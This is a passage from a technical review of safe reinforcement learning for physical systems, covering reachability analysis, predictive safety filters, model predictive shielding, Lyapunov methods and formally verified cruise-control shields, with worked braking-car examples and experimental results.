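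Nobody knows in advance which level to trust, so Fisac and colleagues estimate the disturbance from flight data with a Gaussian process, which RL-CBF also uses, and set D(x) to its 95 per cent confidence interval. Recomputing V for a new D(x) can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the system uses its latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within D(x). If that probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is still positive.

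This check covers only the current state, so it gives a weaker guarantee than checking a whole level of V. The full check requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time.

### The quadrotor experiments

The safety calculation modelled only the quadrotor's altitude and vertical speed. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle stable sideways, and a motion-capture system measured its position. The safe set ran from the floor to a ceiling at 2.8 m. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the controller meant to follow a changing target height.

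In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all its policy weights set to zero, and the model allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor fell until V reached zero near the floor, where the safe controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall. The two controllers then alternated near the boundary, which slowed learning because the algorithm learned little from actions it had not chosen. After about 40 seconds the learned policy made the quadrotor climb, and by 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed the target. From then on, the safe controller took over only during fast descents towards the lower target height of 10 cm.

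In the second experiment, the system could update D(x). Ten seconds of data produced a range that was too narrow and a safe set that was too large. As the measured disturbances approached the edge of this range, the confidence check switched control to the safe controller and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the system computed a better safe set, between the first two in size, and the learned policy resumed following the target.

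For the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor and allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the ground, creating a disturbance the model did not include. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safe controller was still active. With the check, the safe controller took over as soon as the measurements near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the airflow.

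The crashes show on real hardware that a hard guarantee can fail when the bound behind it is wrong. The confidence check prevented them in this test, but its guarantee was only local, and the paper shows just one flight with the check and one without.

### The cost of the grid

A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 cells for the braking car, which has two state variables, and 10²⁰ cells for a quadrotor model with ten. A computer that updated a billion cells a second would need more than 3,000 years for one pass over the quadrotor grid, and the calculation needs many passes.

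Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of state variables, and say they kept their examples small for this reason. They suggest splitting larger systems into loosely connected parts. A later simulation study, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), reduces computation by updating the previous safe set when new data arrive instead of starting from scratch.

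Set-based reachability avoids the grid by enclosing all the states the system might be in within one simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. A box in ten dimensions needs only 20 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The method then calculates a shape that contains every state the system could reach from the first shape. If none of these shapes overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe over the period checked.

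The method loses precision. Suppose the car is braking fully, and its last sensor reading, 40 m at 20 m/s, may be up to a second old. The car is then somewhere on the path between that state and 22.5 m at 15 m/s, and it can stop in time from every state on this path. But the smallest box around the path also contains 22.5 m at 20 m/s, from which the car would crash, so the check fails even though the car is safe.

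Each new shape also encloses every state that could follow from the impossible states in the last one. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, warns that this error builds up quickly when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Set-based methods also usually check one given controller, whereas the value function V describes the best that any controller could do.

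### The predictive safety filter

A method can also avoid the grid by checking only whether the next state is recoverable, as the recovery-based shields described earlier do. One plan that ends safely is enough to show that it is.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, build a predictive safety filter on this idea. It adapts model predictive control, a standard engineering method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. When the policy proposes an action u_π, the filter searches for a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that solves

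minimise ‖u_π − u₀‖

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every planned state in the safe set, every action within the actuator limits, and the last state, x_N, in a terminal set.

The terminal set is a small region in which the designer already has a controller that keeps the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it could contain every state in which the car has stopped with a gap of zero or more. If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the nearest action that can, which makes it a form of action projection.

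When the search finds no full-length plan, the system still has the remainder of the last successful plan, which leads to the terminal set in fewer steps. The filter searches again with this shorter horizon, and when no steps are left, the terminal controller takes over. With a perfect model, a system that starts with a safe plan will therefore always have one.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, with decisions every second and a horizon of five steps. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter makes the car hold its speed instead, because four seconds of full braking can then still stop it in time. With a four-step horizon, the car would have to brake fully at once, however far away the obstacle was, because otherwise it could not stop within four steps. A shorter horizon reduces computation but makes the filter more cautious.

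### Planning with an uncertain model

Real systems drift from the plan, so Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the safe set, the actuator limits and the terminal set when calculating it. The margin grows with each step of the plan because errors accumulate. The filter also keeps its plans out of regions where the learned model is too uncertain.

They prove that, with a chosen probability, the system respects its limits over the whole run and not just at each step. The proof needs a terminal set with its controller, a first plan that works, and a model whose stated error bounds hold with the chosen probability. It also assumes that feedback can steer the system back towards its plan after a small deviation. Under the theorem, any amount of shrinking makes a small enough model error tolerable, but there is no practical figure for that error. They chose the margins for their test by running simulations.

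In that test, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position where the motor could switch off. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, and the chosen margins shrank the terminal set by about 38 per cent. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

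The main weakness is again the reliance on a model. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the assumptions can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second planning problem that penalises constraint violations rather than forbidding them, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

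### Model predictive shielding

Bastani replaces the search for a plan with the simulation of a fixed backup controller. His method, model predictive shielding, is a recovery-based shield that works as follows:

1. Simulate one step with the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches an invariant set, where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, and every state on the way is safe, execute the proposed action.
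4. Otherwise, execute the backup controller's action.

The safety proof has two cases. If the shield accepts the policy's action, it has just checked that the backup can recover from the next state. If the shield rejects the action, the system moves one step along a recovery that the shield checked earlier, so the rest of that recovery is still available. A system that starts in the invariant set therefore stays safe, provided the simulation is exact.

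The check takes time proportional to N. With N = 100, it simulates at most about 100 steps, even for the ten-variable quadrotor, whose grid would have 10²⁰ cells. If the computer runs out of time, it can safely treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup.

If the car's policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² from the same starting state, this shield brakes at the full 5 m/s², whereas the predictive filter makes a milder correction and holds the speed constant. For both methods, the designer must specify how strong the brakes are but doesn't have to derive the stopping distance, because the simulation computes it.

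The backup controller has two parts. One keeps the system safe near a resting point, such as a stationary car or a hovering quadrotor, and must be proven safe. The other brings the system there and needs no proof, because the shield checks each recovery by simulation. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the second part. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) develops this idea further. A poor recovery policy makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe.

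Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In 200-step runs, the length used in training, the learned policy was completely safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. In 1,000-step runs, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded system stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but could hardly move, because it never left the region around the resting point.

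The longer runs show why a designer might accept the lower reward, since the policy had looked safe under its training conditions. But the proof assumes that the equations are known and contain no randomness, and that any obstacles are measured accurately. It doesn't strictly cover the test, because the region around the resting point came from a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) handles random disturbances with a known distribution by using simulated runs to estimate how far the system may stray from its backup plan. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

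### Lyapunov functions with a dynamics model

Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles at a goal state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The states where the function is at most some constant c form a region. If a policy lowers the function at every step from every state in this region, a system that starts there stays there and eventually reaches the goal. The region is then called a region of attraction.

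Energy is a common candidate for a Lyapunov function. If the goal is to stop the car, its kinetic energy per kilogram, v²/2, falls from 200 to 112.5, 50, 12.5 and 0 during four seconds of full braking. This decrease proves that the car stops, but not that it stops before the obstacle. To prevent a crash, the region of attraction must also lie inside the safe set.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to decide where a system can safely collect data. The designer supplies this function, an approximate dynamics model and an initial policy that works near the goal. A statistical model, such as a Gaussian process, learns the errors in the dynamics model and gives a confidence interval for the next state.

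The algorithm checks on a grid of states whether the Lyapunov function decreases even at the unfavourable end of this interval. It requires a slightly larger decrease than the theorem does, to cover the states between grid points. It then looks for the policy with the largest region of attraction, collects data inside that region, and repeats the calculation with the improved model. The region can grow as the uncertainty shrinks. In a simulated test, the algorithm improved a neural network policy for balancing a pendulum without ever letting the pendulum fall.

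This method depends on a model, and its grid grows with the number of state variables, as the Hamilton–Jacobi grid does. Fisac and colleagues say that this line of work covers stability but not limits on the state, such as a floor.

### Lyapunov functions built from costs

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) derives its Lyapunov function from the costs in a CMDP, not from physical motion. This makes it a test of the common claim that all Lyapunov methods require a system model.

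Write c(x) for the cost in state x, x₀ for the starting state and d for the limit on the expected total cost. The function L(x) acts as an allowance for the cost from state x onwards. It must satisfy L(x₀) ≤ d and, in every state,

L(x) ≥ c(x) + expected L(next state).

A policy that satisfies this inequality in every state has an expected total cost of at most L(x₀), so it stays within the limit. This replaces the single limit on the whole run with a separate constraint in each state.

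To build L, Chow and colleagues start with a baseline policy that respects the limit. They take its expected future cost in each state and add a share of the unused budget. If every step gets an equal share, each share is the unused budget divided by the expected length of the run.

The ten-junction drive from the section on shields shows the effect. Going quickly through a junction carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, and going slowly carries none. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent per drive and the baseline always goes slowly. The unused budget is then 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent for each junction, so the policy may go quickly half the time. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent, compared with the 9.6 per cent that the probabilistic shield allowed.

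The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next update. If the calculations are exact, every policy in the sequence respects the limit. However, the best policy within the limit may lie outside the set that L allows. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable L allows the best policy when the baseline is close enough to that policy, but they admit that this condition is hard to check.

### Whether Lyapunov methods need a model

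The exact calculation uses the probability of moving from each state to every other state, so it needs a model. For large or unknown systems, Chow and colleagues replace it with neural networks that learn from data. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) states that the earlier proofs cover only finite, known CMDPs, and that the evidence for other cases is experimental.

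The 2019 paper extends the method to continuous actions such as braking force. One version adjusts the policy's parameters after each update until they satisfy the constraints, and another adds a layer to the network that corrects each action. CPO without its line search is a special case of the first version. Chow and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real indoor robot, and report a better balance between performance and safety than CPO or the Lagrangian method. They claim safety throughout training only when neural network errors are ignored, and they include a recovery step similar to CPO's for when those errors cause violations.

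The claim is therefore wrong about the algorithms but mostly right about the guarantees. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists Chow and colleagues' methods as CMDP cost constraints, which puts them close to constrained optimisation. These methods can run on a cost signal and a limit, without equations of motion, but even their exact guarantee covers only an average cost. Using a Lyapunov function to guarantee where a physical system will go still requires a model of how the system moves.

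Chow and colleagues' method can run without a model, but it still needs external knowledge. For the braking car, it must start from a policy, such as early braking, that already crashes on no more than 1 per cent of drives, whereas PPO-Lagrangian can start from a random policy.

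## A machine-checked proof for adaptive cruise control

The grid-based shield needed extra distance because it rounded the car's position, and the barrier function was only as reliable as the hand calculation behind it. Theorem proving works directly with the equations of motion, so it needs no grid, and a computer program checks each step of the safety argument. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies theorem proving to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead.

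### A program that includes the motion

A controller makes decisions in steps, but the car moves continuously between them. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving statements about such mixed systems, which it describes as hybrid programs. These resemble ordinary computer programs, except that a line can be a differential equation. A hybrid program can also leave a choice open, and a proof must then cover every option.

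The program for the braking car has two parts, which repeat any number of times:

ctrl: set a to −B or, if d ≥ G, set a to A

plant: d′ = −v and v′ = a, for at most T seconds and while v ≥ 0

Here d is the gap, v the speed and a the acceleration. B is the strength of the brakes, A the acceleration available and T the longest time between two decisions. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the gap is at least G. The safety claim is

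d ≥ v²/(2B) → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means any number of repetitions. The formula means that if the car starts with enough room to stop, the gap never becomes negative, whatever the controller chooses. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same program for a train that has to stop before a fixed point on the track.

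To find G, consider a car that accelerates for the full T seconds and then brakes. It covers vT + AT²/2 while accelerating and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The sum of the two distances is

G = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

With A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1, a car at 20 m/s covers 21 m in the first second and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 48.4 m to stop, so G is 69.4 m. At the usual starting gap of 60 m, the car may not accelerate.

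In Fulton and Platzer's own model, both cars move, and the program tracks the distance between them and their relative speed. The following car can brake, accelerate or, if both cars are travelling at the same speed, hold its speed. When the leading car is stationary, the model's condition for accelerating is the same as the one above.

### Proving the claim

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, accepts a proof step only if it follows from the logic's rules. The program can repeat any number of times, so its runs can't be checked one by one. The proof therefore needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after each repetition. For the car, the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B), which describes the recoverable states from the first section.

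The proof then has four parts:

- The invariant is true at the start by assumption.
- It implies d ≥ 0, because v²/(2B) is never negative.
- Braking preserves it, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.
- Accelerating preserves it, because a gap of at least G leaves room to stop even after the full T seconds.

These parts reduce to inequalities between polynomials, which a computer can decide without help. According to Feng and colleagues, this is possible whenever the equations of motion have polynomial solutions and the model contains no unknown functions.

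Other systems may need human guidance, particularly in finding the invariant. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists invariant generation among the tasks that KeYmaera X can automate. But *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), which proves the safety of a decision module for driving within a lane, used invariants found by hand. Differential dynamic logic has been used for longer outside machine learning, and *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs for highway traffic, aircraft collision avoidance and the European Train Control System.

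### One proof for every car

The proof treats A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for all their positive values. The same proof therefore covers a lorry that brakes at 3 m/s², which needs a gap of 101.7 m before it may accelerate. With ten decisions a second, the original car needs only 42.8 m. At that rate, the shield with 10 m cells required 400 m even to allow braking.

A test drive covers only one combination of values. A car that accelerates at a distance of 70 m and a speed of 20 m/s can still stop in time, but at 21 m/s the same car needs 74.9 m and crashes. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that modern autonomous systems are too complex for testing alone to make them safe, and that formal verification reduces the testing needed by ruling out large classes of errors during design.

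### The controller monitor and the model monitor

The proof covers the hybrid program, which does not contain the learned policy. ModelPlex, an algorithm in KeYmaera X, connects the proof to the policy by turning the proven claim into checks that a computer can run while the car drives, each with its own proof of correctness.

The controller monitor receives a state and an action, and returns true if the verified controller could have chosen that action. For the car, braking always passes, and accelerating passes when the gap is at least G. Fulton and Platzer use this monitor for action masking, so the learning system chooses only among actions that pass.

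The model monitor receives the previous state, the action and the new state, and returns true if the equations of motion could have produced the change. For a car that starts with a gap of 100 m and a speed of 20 m/s and brakes fully for one second, the model predicts a gap of 82.5 m and a speed of 15 m/s. If the sensors show 82 m and 16 m/s, the monitor returns false. The paper's example monitor uses exact equations, so a designer with real sensors would have to include measurement error in the model.

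Fulton and Platzer call their method Justified Speculative Control. They prove that if the environment matches the model, every state the system visits during training is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The same holds for the trained policy if the designer also supplies a fallback known to be safe. Learning is still useful because the proof shows that a set of actions is safe, but not which of them is best.

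### What happens when the model is wrong

When the model monitor returns false, the method lets the learning system take any action until the observations match the model again. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions is no longer justified, because it came from a model that has just turned out to be inaccurate.

Fisac and colleagues made the opposite choice and had the safe controller take over their quadrotor when measurements contradicted the model. Their approach is better for a car with worn brakes, since full braking is still the best way to avoid the obstacle. But if the model is wrong about the direction in which an action moves the machine, the supposedly safe action could make matters worse. The proof in Justified Speculative Control doesn't cover what happens after a mismatch.

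A variant of the method at least gives the learning system a goal in this situation. It measures how far the observed behaviour is from the model and rewards actions that reduce this distance.

### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simple simulation with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. They trained one policy with the monitors and one without, then ran each from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. A run counted as steady if the car neither crashed nor lost track of the leader. These are the results after 100,000 training steps in an environment that matched the model.

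| | Starts that led to a crash | Starts that led to falling behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Q-learning with the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The monitored system also had no crashes during training, as the theorem predicts, but it fell behind the leading car from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitors led to significantly fewer cases of falling behind, whereas in their figures there were more than five times as many. The monitors increased the number of steady runs, though neither policy learned to follow the leading car well. The experiment supports the safety theorem but provides little evidence of useful driving.

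In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5 per cent chance of moving the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for. Between three and seven starting states led to a crash with the monitors, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,500 without them.

The last experiment compared the standard method with the variant that rewards a return to modelled behaviour. When the simulator disturbed the cars with a probability of 50 per cent, 34 starting states led to a crash under the variant and 41 under the standard method. At 5 per cent, there were two under the variant and three under the standard method. These are single counts with no measure of random variation, and Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary.

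### A valid proof and worn brakes

Now suppose the car's brakes are worn and deliver only 4 m/s², while the model still assumes 5 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 75 m from the obstacle. The controller monitor permits acceleration because 75 m is more than the required 69.4 m. One second later the car is travelling at 22 m/s with 54 m left. The worn brakes need 60.5 m to stop it, so the whole manoeuvre needs 81.5 m. The car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h.

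The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to this car.

The model monitor doesn't prevent the crash either. The car accelerated exactly as the model predicted, so the first mismatch appears only after a second of braking. By then the car is travelling at 18 m/s and needs 40.5 m to stop, but only 34 m remain, so no available action can avoid the crash.

With the correct value of B, the formula would have blocked the acceleration. The designer could deliberately set B low, at 3 m/s² for example, but the car would have to wait for a gap of 101.7 m before accelerating, even with good brakes. Later methods are meant to avoid this choice between risk and excessive caution by learning about the brakes as the car drives.

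### Keeping several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of possible models, each with its own proof and monitors. The system discards a model when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model.

For the car, the set could contain models with braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s², for which the required gaps are 101.7, 81.5 and 69.4 m. A gap of 75 m is too short under the first two models, so the car doesn't accelerate. If it then brakes for a second and slows from 20 to 16 m/s, only the 4 m/s² model matches the measured braking and stays in the set. From then on, the car needs a gap of 81.5 m to accelerate from 20 m/s, instead of the 101.7 m required under the most cautious model.

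An active version of the method prefers actions that help to rule out models. For example, it might brake lightly while the obstacle is still far away, which would have revealed the worn brakes in time.

Writing a separate proof for each model would be a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer developed programs that change a model and its proof together. One replaces a symbol with a measured value, another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, and a third turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. Another program builds a model with linear equations entirely from recorded data.

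The new method was tested on cruise control with an unknown factor that strengthened or weakened the car's acceleration and changed between training runs. Over 1,000 runs, it had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and it earned more reward.

The safety theorem requires one of the initial models to be correct. If the true braking strength is 2 m/s² and the lowest candidate is 3 m/s², the system can crash before it has discarded all the models. Once no models remain, the basic algorithm allows every action, because it forbids only actions that are unsafe under a remaining model.

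### Learning from images

The monitors described so far need exact positions and speeds, which a simulator can provide but a camera can't. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) adds a neural network that finds the safety-relevant objects in an image. The network is trained beforehand on artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background. The controller monitor uses the detected positions, while the policy learns from the whole image. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the system picks a safe one at random.

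Their condition for safe acceleration adds a margin to the formula for G to allow for errors in the detected position. At 20 m/s and with a margin of 2 m, the braking car needs 71.4 m before it may accelerate.

Hunt and colleagues compared this system with plain PPO in simulated cruise control and three other simulated environments, which involved collecting objects or reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. Plain PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the environment, and the monitored system took none. The monitored system also earned a higher final reward in cruise control, at 967 compared with 529. Final rewards were about the same in the other three environments.

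One environment rewarded the agent for cleaning up messes, and new messes appeared whenever it hit an obstacle, so it could earn more reward by causing collisions. The monitor prevented this, although neither system learned the task well.

The proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds a known limit. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but this one seems the hardest to meet. A detector can perform well on its training images and still miss a pedestrian in unusual light. The test environments had simple graphics, and Hunt and colleagues recommend applying defences against adversarial images to the detector next. Their system also has no model monitor, so it wouldn't detect worn brakes.

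### Measuring the brakes while driving

A list of candidate models can't contain every possible braking strength. Feng and colleagues instead write the proof with bounds on the unknown quantities and tighten these bounds as measurements arrive. The shield uses the worst value within the bounds, so it permits more actions as the bounds tighten.

Suppose the designer is certain that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², and their true strength is 4 m/s². With the bound of 3, the car needs a gap of 101.7 m before it may accelerate. Measurements of its braking have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-ten-million chance that a bound calculated from them is wrong. At this level of confidence, a single measurement of 4 m/s² shows only that the brakes deliver at least 1.4 m/s², which is weaker than the bound the designer already had. A hundred measurements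 with an average of 4 m/s² raise the bound to 3.74 m/s², and the required gap falls to 85.7 m.

Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong, so the guarantee is now probabilistic. The designer sets a total failure probability, called the safety budget, and each update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the system keeps using its current bounds. A second learned policy determines when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine.

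This policy must choose which measurements to use without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could discard the unfavourable ones and produce a bound that is too optimistic. For similar reasons, the system can't reuse a measurement in a later control step.

Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield, using three random seeds. The policies trained with the fixed shield received the same estimates of the unknown quantities, but the fixed shield didn't use them.

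| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

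Neither shield allowed any crashes during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost. In the bridge task, the robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river, because its shield couldn't account for where the bridge was.

The designer still has to supply considerable knowledge. For the trains on varied tracks, this includes the form of the equations, the distribution of the measurement errors and a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Feng and colleagues argue that such assumptions are easier to check than those behind Gaussian processes, which RL-CBF and the quadrotor used. That is plausible for the slope of a railway line, which engineers can survey, but less so for the behaviour of other drivers.

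The tasks in the experiments required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that learning to write such models and proofs takes effort. Once the proofs exist, the shield adds less than 15 per cent to the training time.

### Verifying a policy after training

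A designer can also train a policy without protection and then try to prove that it is safe. The proof concerns the policy itself, so the finished system needs no filter.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) considered neural networks too complex to verify efficiently. Their method, VIPER, presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trains a network and then a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether the gap is less than 70 m. VIPER keeps the tree small by concentrating its training on states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. The trees in their experiments had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned as much reward as the networks.

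To verify a tree, a program combines it with the equations of motion and searches for a state from which the system fails. If no such state exists, the tree is safe under the model. For a tree that accelerates the car whenever the gap is at least 70 m and brakes otherwise, the search could return a gap of 70 m and a speed of 22 m/s. From that state, the car would need 80.6 m to accelerate for a second and then stop.

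Bastani and colleagues applied this to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to return a ball that bounces off the other three walls. To prove that the paddle never misses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The search found a case in which the paddle missed the ball, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed this. For a cart balancing a pole, the safety check covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the motion.

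Bastani and colleagues did not have the equations of motion for the Atari version of *Pong*, so they could verify only that small changes in the input would not change the tree's action. Verifying safety after training therefore also requires a model, and a wrong model undermines the result just as it does with a shield.

Direct verification of neural networks has since advanced, but the networks are still small. Those that Vertovec and colleagues checked in 2025 had at most a few hundred units per layer and represented barrier functions, not policies. For policies, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same logic as Fulton and Platzer to verify neural networks that control cars.

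Verification that starts after training can't make the training itself safe, however fast it is. Every update changes the policy, and a proof about one version doesn't apply to the next. Fulton and Platzer therefore consider verification after training appropriate only where the learning phase is not safety-critical, as in a simulator. A controller monitor can protect the car from the first training step because it checks each proposed action without analysing the network. For the braking car, the monitor evaluates one inequality per decision, regardless of the network's size.

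## The families compared on the same tasks

Fulton and Platzer masked unsafe actions, RL-CBF projected them onto the safe range, and Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor replaced them with a safe controller's actions. These systems had different tasks and models, so their results can't show which correction works best or how any of the corrections compares with a cost limit.

### One safe set, three corrections

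Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks and gave all three the same safe set. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a quadrotor in place against random disturbances of limited size. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two actions. An action counted as safe if it could lead only to states inside a control-invariant set computed beforehand.

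The comparison used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. Two were versions of PPO, one choosing actions from a continuous range and the other from a list. The other three can also learn from data that earlier policies collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, a successor to DDPG, choose from a continuous range, and the deep Q-network (DQN) chooses from a list.

Krasowski and colleagues knew of no way to mask a continuous range, so they designed one that shrinks the policy's range to fit the safe range. If a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way and only 10 degrees either way is safe, a proposal of 30 degrees becomes 10 and a proposal of 15 becomes 5. The two ranges must have the same centre, so the method can't be used for the braking car. Its full range runs from −5 to +2 m/s², but close to the obstacle only hard braking is safe.

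All the filtered policies stayed safe, while the unprotected algorithms still had violations after training converged. On the quadrotor task, the filter that replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones earned the highest reward on average and intervened the least.

Projection did worse partly because it puts the system on the edge of what is safe. Suppose the braking car is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the policy proposes to accelerate. The nearest safe action is to hold speed, after which the car is 40 m away and must brake fully. A random safe action might brake the car at 2.5 m/s², leaving it about 10 m to spare. Small rounding errors at the edge also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Masking did well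 on the pendulum, but its results on the quadrotor were mixed.

This ranking may not carry over to other systems, because both tasks are small and the shared centre put masking at a disadvantage. It also leaves out constrained optimisation, because none of the unprotected algorithms had a cost limit.

### Which action the policy should learn from

After a correction, the action the machine carried out differs from the one the policy proposed. Suppose that, in the same state, the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² but a backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car travels 17.5 m, earning a reward of 17.5, and ends up 42.5 m from the obstacle, moving at 15 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording such a step for training. The penalty of 10 in the table is only an example.

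| What the record contains | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | accelerate | 17.5 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | accelerate | 7.5 |
| Executed action | brake | 17.5 |
| Both, as two entries | accelerate; brake | 7.5; 17.5 |

Recording the proposed action is consistent if the filter counts as part of the environment, even though the car never accelerated. In that environment, a proposal to accelerate here always leads to braking. As with Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, though, training does not discourage the policy from repeating the proposal.

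Recording the executed action causes no problems for DQN because DQN estimates the future reward of each action. A record of braking improves the estimate for braking, even if DQN didn't select that action.

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it assumes that the recorded actions were sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating with 99 per cent probability and braking with 1 per cent, and the car reaches this state 100 times. The filter makes the car brake every time, whichever action the policy proposes. Neither proposal is better, so the update should not change the policy.

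If the records contain the proposals, there are about 99 entries for accelerating and one for braking. Because braking is rarer, its entry shifts the policy 99 times as much as each entry for accelerating, so the effects of the two groups cancel out even if the algorithm has misjudged the value of the outcome. If the records contain the executed actions, all 100 entries are for braking. If the algorithm has then slightly undervalued the outcome, every entry pushes the policy away from braking and towards accelerating, which the filter has to correct.

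The experiments fit this account. PPO with a replacement filter learned markedly worse when it trained on executed actions. Averaged over all five algorithms, training on executed actions helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

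Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the best results for both corrections. It led to the fewest interventions and, on average, to more reward than the unprotected algorithms earned. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible, and would record the executed action only for off-policy algorithms such as DQN, SAC and TD3.

### Setting the penalty with a Lagrangian method

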